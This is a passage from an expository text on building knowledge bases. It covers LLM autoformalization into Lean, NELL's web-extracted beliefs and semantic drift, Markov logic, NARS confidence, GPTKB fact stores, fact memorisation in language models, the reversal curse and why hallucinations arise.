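Newer models do much better, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested the translation of 227 university-level statements into the language of the proof assistant Lean, which can check that a statement is well formed but not that it keeps the original meaning. A system built on GPT-5.2, which could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages, produced well-formed statements in 87.2% of cases, but two language models used as judges accepted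 only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections, so at least 24% of all the system's translations were valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

One of these errors concerned a group of matrices. In the textbook, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix, on the unstated assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. The system's translation was therefore false, although the original statement was true and the translation followed Lean's rules.

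Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% from each. A closer review of the 54 valid translations it rejected found only four real errors, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge or flawed textbook statements. The errors found make up 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's valid translations and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The true rates may be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

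Feedback from a formal checker can make misleading output more common. Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages, with no other tool, raised the number of valid statements from 54 to 203 and the number accepted as faithful from 45 to 127. But the number that were valid but rejected as unfaithful also rose, from 9 to 76. Once repaired, a statement that would have been kept out of a knowledge base as malformed can enter it with the wrong meaning.

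### Errors in knowledge-graph entries

Many projects need something simpler than full logic, so they use a language model to fill a knowledge graph, a semantic network of triples that each link two things by a relation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* They later added newer models and had seven, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, extract triples from 17 research articles on children's mental well-being. Most averaged about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, and seldom made up content. GPT-4.1 assigned the scores, and it had exactly matched human experts' scores on 81% of a sample.

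*KGCQual* (2026) found that every system it tested had more trouble with the relation between two things than with the things themselves. The telescope problem is similar, because both parses have the same man and telescope but differ in how the two are related.

Researchers now use language models to check the triples as well. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a project that kept a triple from a textbook only if two different models judged it correct. This test rejected 1,843 of 8,000 triples, or 23%. However, language models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the two judgments are not independent. *TRIAGE* (2026) lists three checks for a new triple, which are whether the source text supports it, whether it fits the permitted vocabulary, and whether it contradicts anything already known. A false triple, such as the claim that the man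 had the telescope, could pass all three checks.

Language models can also make human checking more efficient. In the audit by Brunello and colleagues, Gemma 4 wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. By starting with the flagged items, reviewers could bring the collection to 90% accuracy after checking about a fifth of it. They would have had to check more than three-quarters if they had taken the items in no particular order.

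### Choosing the symbols

Supplying the symbols in advance, as in the 2025 tests, removes a large part of the work that Cyc's staff did. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, show how much depends on it with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A translator could write:

```
for every student x, there is an exam y such that Passed(x, y)
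for every student x, PassedSomeExam(x)
for every student x, there are an exam y and a grade g
    such that Grade(x, y, g) and Sufficient(g)
```

All three are acceptable translations, but they support different inferences. If someone later adds the fact that Ann passed only the chemistry exam, it follows from that fact and the first version that, if Ann is a student, chemistry is an exam. The second version has no exams, and only the third has grades.

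A program that translates one sentence at a time may use "Passed" for one document and "PassedSomeExam" for the next. Both translations can be correct, but the engine cannot connect them until somebody adds a rule relating the two symbols. The survey found that almost no existing method treats choosing symbols as a separate task, and that systems able to translate whole collections of documents reliably were "almost entirely absent". The accuracy figures for single sentences therefore don't show whether a language model could build a knowledge base on the scale Lenat wanted.

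## NELL: beliefs gathered from the web with confidence scores

Web pages repeat most well-known facts many times in different words, so a program can misread or skip most of the sentences that state a fact and still find it. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which a team at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, relied on this repetition. It ran day and night, extracting facts from web pages into a knowledge base and learning to extract them better. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days.

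### One cycle

The team gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 examples of each. They also entered constraints, such as that every athlete is a person, no city is a person, and only an athlete can play for a team. NELL learned from 2 billion sentences taken from 500 million web pages, and it could also search the live web.

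Four extractors proposed new facts:

- The pattern learner looked for phrases that occur with known examples. From known cities it could learn the phrase "mayor of X", then collect other names that fill the gap.
- The list reader searched for pages containing several known examples and took the other entries in the same list or table.
- The word-form classifier judged a name by its spelling and wording. Ending in "peak" counted in favour of a mountain.
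- The rule learner looked for regularities in the stored facts. One of its rules was that an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league, with a probability of 0.90.

Each proposal was a candidate with a probability. For the first two extractors, this was 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted patterns or lists that produced the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, three give 0.875 and four give 0.9375. The formula would be correct if each pattern were wrong half the time, independently of the others.

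NELL discarded candidates that broke a constraint. It promoted a remaining candidate to a belief, its term for an accepted fact, if one extractor gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several extractors proposed it with lower probabilities. NELL then retrained the extractors on the enlarged store and began the next cycle.

### One belief from page to promotion

Hugging Face's *Never Ending Language Learning (NELL)*, which documents a late copy of NELL's knowledge base, shows the record for the belief that Aspect Medical Systems is a biotech company. In February 2011, in cycle 215, the list reader found the name on two web pages. In March 2018, in cycle 1103, the pattern learner found it in six phrases, including "research support from" four times and "educational grant from" twice. Two extractors now supported the candidate belief, and NELL promoted it with a confidence score of 0.924.

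None of the six phrases implies that the company works in biotechnology, and a university or a charity can also give research support. NELL linked the phrases to biotechnology because such phrases often occurred with the names of biotech companies already in its knowledge base. The result is roughly right, but Aspect made brain monitors for use during anaesthesia, so "medical-device company" would be more exact.

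### What NELL gathered, and how much was true

In its first 66 cycles NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues drew a sample of 100 from each third of the run and had people judge them:

| Cycles | Beliefs promoted | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Overall precision, the share of beliefs that are true, was about 74%, so the store contained roughly 63,000 false beliefs. Because the samples were small, each precision figure could be off by up to ten percentage points, but the fall in precision is much larger than that.

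One reason for the fall is that the easiest facts came first. Another is that NELL can run out of true members to add to a category and still find false ones. The number of new cities fell from 4,311 in the first third of the run to 1,002 in the last, and nearly all of those were correct. The number of new card games rose from 584 to 2,472, and none of the 25 that judges sampled from the last third was a card game. Spam from gambling sites had produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Across the seven categories the team examined closely, card games made up 6% of new beliefs at the start and 38% at the end.

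People did little to correct NELL during this run. Every ten cycles, someone spent a few minutes reviewing the learned rules and approved 92% of them.

By July 2017, after 1,064 cycles, NELL had about 117 million beliefs, including weakly supported ones. Only 3.81 million, about 3%, were high-confidence. The team also tested versions of NELL from twelve points between 2010 and 2016, judging about 11,000 extractions by hand, and found that its reading had become more accurate. This doesn't show that accuracy had recovered across the whole knowledge base, because the test covered only the 1,000 most confident new extractions for each category or relation, whereas the 2010 samples covered everything NELL had promoted. Accuracy also remained uneven, at over 95% for rivers and body parts but well below 50% for capital cities.

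By then people were correcting NELL much more. Over the first 802 cycles they sent it 85,088 pieces of feedback, about 1,500 a month, nearly all of them pointing out false beliefs. In the first two years most of the feedback came from the research team, and later most came from visitors to the project's website.

### How one error leads to others

NELL correctly classified cookies as baked goods. Its pattern learner then took the phrase "X are enabled in", found on web pages about browsers, as a sign that X is a baked good, and proposed "persistent cookies", which are small files that a website leaves on a computer. The word-form classifier also classified them as baked goods because the name ends in "cookies", so NELL promoted the proposal to a belief. Sentences about deleting cookies and deleting files later led NELL to classify computer files as baked goods too.

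Researchers call this semantic drift. It can affect any program that trains on its own output, because each false belief becomes an example from which the extractors learn more bad patterns.

The NELL team's main defence against errors was to compare the results of different extractors. If two extractors are each wrong about one candidate in ten and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one candidate in a hundred. More than half of the promoted beliefs had support from more than one extractor. But the errors about cookies were not independent, because both extractors had learned from the same belief.

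The constraints also helped if somebody had defined a competing category. Many of the people NELL wrongly put in the category "machine learning author" were computer scientists from other fields. The team thought adding categories for those fields would have helped, because NELL could have used their members as examples of what to exclude.

A constraint can also preserve a mistake. In *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic*, Jiang, Lowd and Dou describe how NELL first promoted the belief that Los Angeles County is a city. NELL later found stronger evidence that it was a county, but NELL's constraints don't allow anything to be both, so it rejected the correct candidate. The 2010 version never withdrew a promoted belief.

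### Which kind of learning is this?

Like MRS, the deductive database in the Socrates example, NELL stores readable statements, and adding one can enlarge the deductive closure. But nobody told NELL that Aspect was a biotech company, and the pages it read did not imply it. Even with every belief and every page, an observer could not predict what NELL would add next without knowing the promotion formula and the extractors' other preferences. In Dietterich's classification, this is inductive learning. NELL learned by being told only when people corrected it or supplied the first examples and constraints.

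Statistics have more influence in NELL than in the parser that uses word counts to rank readings. Storing a wrong fact does not change that parser's counts, so it reads the next sentence the same way. In NELL, a false belief changes both the answers to queries and how the program reads from then on.

### Markov logic: weights on rules

Hugging Face's page warns that NELL's scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.924 does not mean that 92.4% of such beliefs are true. Jiang and colleagues tried to turn the scores into probabilities with Markov logic, which attaches a weight to each rule. A possible world is one way of making every statement true or false, and its probability is

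P(world) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …).

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ is the number of cases in which the rule holds in that world, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional case that satisfies a rule of weight w makes a world e^w times as probable. A world that breaks a rule of infinite weight has probability 0.

Suppose the evidence that Los Angeles County is a city has a weight of 1.5, and the evidence that it is a county has a weight of 2.5. These numbers are invented. Considered separately, the two statements would have probabilities of 82% and 92%. The rule that nothing is both a city and a county excludes one of the four possible worlds and leaves three:

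| World | exp(total weight) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 6% |
| City only | 4.48 | 25% |
| County only | 12.18 | 69% |

The order in which the evidence arrived makes no difference, so the early mistake no longer blocks the correct answer.

Jiang and colleagues applied Markov logic to NELL's store after 165 cycles and tested it on 4,511 facts, mostly about sport. NELL's own promotions had a precision of 80% and included 58% of the true facts. The best version of Markov logic, which had learned its weights from 9,887 facts labelled by people, reached 84% on both measures. Without any labels, the method found 75% of the true facts, but its precision fell to 69%.

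A version with labels but no constraints scored 0.82 on a combined measure of precision and coverage, against 0.84 for the best version. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from learning how far to trust NELL's scores. The constraints did more to improve the ranking of facts by probability.

Considering all the facts together also takes a lot of computation. NELL had more than 943,000 candidate facts by then, so the researchers divided them by subject and ignored distant connections.

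### NARS: how much evidence there is

A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designed the reasoning system NARS for programs that can never collect all the relevant evidence. In *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (2012) gives each belief two numbers:

frequency f = w⁺/w  and  confidence c = w/(w + k)

The total amount of evidence is w, and w⁺ is the part that supports the belief. The constant k is usually 1. Confidence in this sense depends only on the amount of evidence, so a program can assign high confidence to the judgment that a statement is nearly always false.

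Suppose a program has checked four birds and found that three can fly. Its belief that birds fly has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.80. Another program has checked 400 birds, of which 300 can fly. Its frequency is also 0.75, but its confidence is 400/401, or 0.998. If each program then checks a penguin, the first program's frequency drops to 3/5 = 0.60, while the second's drops only to 300/401, or 0.748.

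NARS combines separate bodies of evidence by adding them up. If the first program had instead received a report that 15 of 16 other birds can fly, it would have had 18 positive cases out of 20, for a frequency of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.95.

NARS combines two bodies of evidence only if they do not overlap. Each belief has a list of the inputs it is based on, and if two lists share an input, NARS keeps the belief with the higher confidence instead of combining the two. A similar record in NELL could have shown that both votes for "persistent cookies" depended on the same earlier belief. But these lists have a maximum length, so NARS can eventually miss an overlap.

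New evidence can also weaken old beliefs. Temple University's *Inference Rules* shows NARS handling three conflicting statements from a user. The first two, both with a frequency of 1, are that A is a kind of B (confidence 0.60) and that B is a kind of C (confidence 0.30). The third is that A is not a kind of C (confidence 0.80). NARS lowers the frequency of the first statement to 0.86 and that of the second, which had the least evidence, to 0.47. The 2010 version of NELL would have kept whichever beliefs it promoted first.

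None of this protects NARS from a falsehood that many sources repeat. If a user enters a statement without specifying its frequency and confidence, NARS sets them to 1 and 0.9, the equivalent of nine pieces of positive evidence. It counts each repetition as a separate input, so a hundred copies of a false claim would raise the confidence to 0.999. Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty* warns that high confidence makes a belief less sensitive to new evidence but does not bring it closer to reality.

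### Fact stores in 2026

NELL's newest beliefs date from 2018 or early 2019. A late copy of the knowledge base contains 2.77 million beliefs, and the Hugging Face page suggests that as many as 30% of them may be wrong.

People who build knowledge bases for practical use have demanded much higher accuracy. According to *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023), YAGO, which was built largely from Wikipedia, owes part of its success to its measured accuracy of over 95%. Google did not deploy its Knowledge Vault, partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%.

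Wikidata is far larger than NELL ever was, with more than 100 million entries and over a billion statements. Volunteers and their programs have edited this sister project of Wikipedia since 2012. Editors can attach a source to each statement, and almost anyone can correct a mistake.

Researchers have also begun to extract fact stores from language models. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a store of 100 million facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a manual check of 100 facts, 75% were correct, 14% were wrong, and the rest could not be judged, mostly because part of the statement made no sense. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found that this accuracy was well below what earlier tests had suggested. Those tests mostly cover facts researchers already have.

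A newer store, GPTKB 2.0, is smaller and more accurate. To build it, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*) first asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Their program then asked about every person, place or thing named in the answers, and repeated this for each new set of answers.

Names were a major difficulty because "Munich" is both a city and a film, and more than 300 universities have a "Faculty of Law". For each name, a language model compared the new fact with short descriptions of similar entries and decided whether to reuse one or create a new one. When the program matched a name to an entry with the same name, it was right in 98 of 100 sampled cases. When the names differed, as with "The Big Apple" and New York City, it was right in 91.

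After 70 days the store had 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million things, while NELL had gathered fewer than a quarter of a million beliefs in its first 67 days. Building the store cost $6,992, or about one dollar for every 5,500 facts, compared with roughly $5 for each of Cyc's later assertions. That price excludes the cost of training GPT-5.1, and Cyc's assertions include general rules, which are harder to write than simple facts.

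A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that human judges checked 200 facts against web pages and rated 94.5% true, 2% false, and the rest plausible or implausible. At that 2% rate, the whole store would contain about 770,000 false facts, but four errors in a sample of 200 are consistent with a total anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

Part of the improvement over the earlier store may come from clearer entries. An automatic judge rated 93% of the facts true when it had descriptions of the things they were about, but only 80% without the descriptions.

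About 37% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata. Most of these are probably real, since judges could verify that 96% of the entities they sampled exist.

Researchers can also use these stores to study the language model itself. Even a false fact is useful for this, because it shows what the model gets wrong. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) describes a tool for building such a store from any language model, on any topic. Somebody who doubts a fact in GPTKB 2.0 can trace the chain of questions that led to it, but the chain ends at GPT-5.1, whereas the evidence for Aspect Medical Systems can be traced to particular web pages and phrases.

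## A language model: facts learned from repeated text

GPTKB 2.0 obtained 38.4 million facts by questioning GPT-5.1. The model's developers had trained it to predict text, and that training gave it the ability to answer factual questions without anyone entering the facts into it.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996", about an invented person. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make "October" more probable after "Anya Forger was born on", and does the same for the day and the year. It treats every other sentence the same way, and doesn't mark this one as a fact or store it under Anya's name.

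A toy model shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has only one adjustable score for each month, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. All twelve scores start at 0, so each month has a probability of 1/12, or 8%. The usual training rule changes each score by

change = rate × (target − probability),

where the target is 1 for the month that occurred and 0 for the others. With a rate of 0.5, October's score rises by 0.46 and every other score falls by 0.04, which brings October to 13%. A second occurrence brings it to 19%, and after ten it stands at 72%.

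In a real model, the score for "October" depends on many weights, which also affect the model's predictions about other people's birthdays, recipes and computer code. Training on later text can therefore undo part of the change, and a fact usually has to recur before the model reproduces it reliably, whereas MRS needed to receive "Man(Homer)" only once.

### How many repetitions, and in how many wordings

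This process is hard to study in commercial models. If one of them gives Abraham Lincoln's birthday, it may have learned the date from biographies, or its training text may have contained the same question with the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these people's biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

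In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. After 540 passes through the text, the model could predict it almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Changing the wording and the order of the sentences made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, standard order | 9.7% |
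| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's details from the network's internal values at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier named the employer barely better than chance until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to everything before it in the text, as if it had learned that somebody born on that date, in that city, who went to that university, works at Meta. A question that gives only Anya's name leaves out those details. The classifier's accuracy was higher for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, than for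 the other details, at 33%. When the model had trained on five shuffled rewordings, the classifier could read all six details almost perfectly before any of them appeared.

Repeating the same words more often did not solve the problem. A model more than five times the size still failed after 1,350 passes. Including questions about half of the people in the training text from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with a single wording.

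In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured, in bits, how much a model can store. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their invented birth dates used 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which gives 67,200 possible dates, so storing one takes about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when it appeared 100 times. A birth date therefore takes up the capacity of about 8 weights in the first case and 16 in the second. These figures are averages, and no particular group of eight weights contains Anya's birthday.

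Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights, storing 2 bits per weight, could hold more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight. It also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

Useless text reduces this capacity. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts that came up 100 times. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, like putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of each Wikipedia article, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned from the text alone that passages with the marker were worth storing.

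### The reversal curse

A query to a knowledge base can leave either place in a relation blank. An inference engine can use the single assertion "Mother(MaryLee, Tom)" to answer both who Tom's mother is and who Mary Lee's child is. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often fail to do the same with facts from their training text.

"The Reversal Curse" describes training GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each fact in these sets appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A third set presented its facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

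| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the facts with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also found that the model, when given the description, assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models and more data did not change this result.

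"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each of these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, and the test included only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in one direction.

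The same models readily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", but training on "A is B" does not teach them "B is A".

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) starts its explanation with the direction of training. A sentence that runs from A to B trains the model to predict B from A. The reverse question requires the model to predict A from B, which the sentence does not directly train it to do.

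A model might instead fail because it has not learned that relations such as "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models on invented families. Suppose the text states that Adam is the father of Ben. The question "Who is the son of Adam?" uses the inverse relation but still goes from Adam to Ben, and in the best runs the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question went from Ben to Adam. The models had learned the relation, and the order of the names caused most of the errors. A model that does not generate text from left to right showed no such drop.

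Most remedies also train the model on facts in the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. They argue that collecting more text is not enough, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words and may never appear in both orders.

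Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy that doesn't require training on the reversed fact. They added sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. In a model with a billion weights, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%. They also proved why this can work in a very simple network. A network trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every woman the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. Adding the extra sentences changes which weights training settles on, so that Alice gets the highest score. The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites.

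Another method hides the first name in a sentence and trains the model to fill it in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used this on facts like the one about Daphne Barrington, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 reached 45% on reversed questions. Accuracy fell to 0% if training never required the model to predict the first name. The network's internal values for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model had stored two separate entries. If so, the method resembles typing both "A is B" and "B is A" into a knowledge base that has no rule connecting them.

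Stronger models still have the problem, to a lesser degree. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without working through intermediate steps. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form.

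The multiple-choice result may occur because the options let the model recall a fact in the direction it learned. For example, if the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the club. Intermediate reasoning may help in the same way, since a model can list likely bands and check each one. Such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

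### Why rare facts lead to false answers

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and other researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These answers are hallucinations, plausible false statements produced by a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that a model trained to match its training text should produce some hallucinations, even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and may decline to answer.

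Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are about somebody whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate from this how often a further statement would be about somebody new. If we remove one statement at random and treat it as the next one, it is about somebody absent from the rest only if that person's birthday appeared once, which has a 20% chance. So if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about somebody whose birthday the text never gave. Other people's birthdays don't help predict the missing ones, so a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

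The theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

error ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d.

N is the number of training statements, s is the share that are about people mentioned only once, and w is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, d, measures miscalibration. In the example, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − d, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time if d is zero. With a million statements the minimum is about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no guarantee.

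The model assigns some answers a probability above 1/w, and d is the difference between the share of the model's answers that fall in this group and the share of answers in the training text that do. Next-word training tends to make d small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the model's probabilities for this group up or down would reduce the training error.

The theorem assumes that every training statement is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, that each question has one right answer apart from "I don't know", and that each answer is random and independent of the others. The last assumption suits birthdays but not sums or spelling, where a pattern connects the answers. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher, because real text contains mistakes and many wordings of the same fact. The storage experiments give another reason, because a birthday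 that appears once is far below the 100 repetitions at which storage was already poor.

A model that may answer "I don't know" can avoid the minimum error. If it gives the right date for everybody whose birthday is in the text and answers "I don't know" for everybody else, it makes no errors. The model gives its chosen answers 100% of the time, but the training text always gives a date, so it agrees with those answers only 80% of the time. The difference, d, is therefore 0.2, which cancels s. This removes the minimum error, but the model no longer imitates its training text.

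Developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure after next-word training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing can only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, for example, 90% confident, then giving one point for each right answer and deducting nine for each wrong one. A guess with a 50% chance of being right would then score −4 on average, while "I don't know" would score 0.

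Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that, under similar assumptions, any model that puts some probability on statements outside its training text will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more text alone will not prevent this. Their main assumption is that nothing distinguishes the true statements outside the text from the false ones. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for statements that follow from what the text contains. MRS could derive "Homer is mortal" from the lines typed into it, although that statement was not among them. When MRS had no information about Homer, it returned "nil", because it had no probabilities to spread over the possible answers.

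### Can a program learn facts from data at all?

In *Machine Learning: The Road to Artificial Intelligence?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, makes the stronger claim that no program can learn facts from data. Saba distinguishes knowing how from knowing that. People learn to play the guitar gradually and reach different levels, but they learn that Mars has two moons by being told, and everybody who learns it learns the same thing with the same certainty. Saba reasons that facts are absolutely true, so learning them from data would require zero error. Learning theory shows that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the permitted error approaches zero. Since nobody can supply infinitely many examples, Saba concludes that people discover or deduce facts instead.

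The argument applies the requirements for estimating a rule to the different task of memorising a statement. Its mathematical premise is correct for the sample-size bound used for the gardener's seeds, where the required number of trays is proportional to 1/ε. But ε is the error of a general rule on new cases, and "Mars has two moons" has no new cases. A program that memorises the statement only has to reproduce it, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models reproduced 100,000 biographies almost perfectly after a finite number of repetitions.

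Even a general rule can sometimes be learned from a finite number of examples. If we know that one of the gardener's 861 ranges is right, four trays can be enough to find it. For example, if seeds sprout at 14 and 28 degrees but fail at 13 and 29, the range must be 14 to 28 degrees.

Saba's argument is stronger for rules with no such list of candidates. One example is that if x is larger than y and y is larger than z, then x is larger than z. Another is that an object inside a container is wherever the container is. No finite set of examples proves that such a rule holds for everything. Children use both rules without instruction, and Saba thinks that we inherit such rules genetically and that a program needs symbols and categories to represent them.

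However, that limit is on certainty, and being told a fact does not remove it. A person can be told something false, as MRS was about Zeus. One of Saba's examples of an absolute fact is that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, which is not true on a mountain.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to use such a rule, using rules about inverse relations. They gave their models prompts such as "Adam is the father of Ben. Ben is the son of", with names that had not occurred together in training. With 10,000 training families, accuracy was 13.5% when each family's facts appeared in one set of wordings and 95% when they appeared in ten. The models had therefore learned a pattern that extends to new people, but they still made mistakes, whereas an inference engine applies such a rule without exception.

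### Is it only association?

The rule that raised October's score in the toy model has the same form as a leading account of how animals learn. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that when a dog hears a bell and then gets food, the link between the bell and the food strengthens in proportion to how unexpected the food was. Associationism is the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting such links in response to experience. Critics of neural networks long argued that links of this kind could support pattern recognition but not structured thought.

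Several results above fit the idea that a language model has only associations. The models trained with one fixed biography linked an employer to a birth date and a city because the date and city came before the employer in the text. The reversal curse also fits, because associations can run in only one direction, as when a dog expects food after a bell but not necessarily a bell after food.

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts that the learning is largely associative. Training makes small corrections in response to errors, and much the same method works for language, images and board games. But Rothschild writes that "what associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist". A trained model can work through a problem in steps that look much more like reasoning than conditioning. Berglund and colleagues' results include a small example of this difference,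 in which models that had failed to reverse a fact from training could easily reverse it when it was in the prompt.

Rothschild also qualifies the claim. The network's design matters as well as the learning rule, and earlier associationists had nothing like the components of a modern language model. Deep networks trained on observations of moving bodies do not recover Newton's laws. The success of language models does not show how much of human knowledge is innate, or that people learn in the same way.

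Trained networks can now do things that are hard to explain as only recalling associations. Rothschild points out that they beat people at chess and Go, solve Math Olympiad tests and write poetry. A model cannot solve a new Olympiad problem by repeating a solution from its training text, because the text does not contain one.

These successes fit Rothschild's distinction, because they show what a network can do after training, not that the training was anything other than gradual error correction. They also don't weaken the bound on birthdays. A model can work out the answer to an Olympiad problem from the problem and established mathematics, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from anything else in the text. Better reasoning can at most help it recognise that it has no basis for an answer.

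## Changing one fact in a knowledge base, in a model's weights and in its notes

Some facts change over time, such as who holds an office. Suppose Rosa is mayor of Milltown and Leo wins the next election. Any system that holds the old fact now needs to record the new one, change whatever depended on the old one, such as who chairs the town council, and leave everything else alone.

### Withdrawing a fact and its consequences

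In a knowledge base, the fact might stand beside two rules:

```
Mayor(Rosa, Milltown)
for every x and y: if Mayor(x, y), then ChairsCouncil(x, y)
for every x and y: if ChairsCouncil(x, y), then SignsBudget(x, y)
```

If the inference engine works backwards from each query and stores nothing, somebody only has to replace Rosa with Leo in the first line. But an engine may work forwards and store its conclusions to save time. After the edit, the store would still contain "SignsBudget(Rosa, Milltown)", and it would look like any fact a person had typed in.

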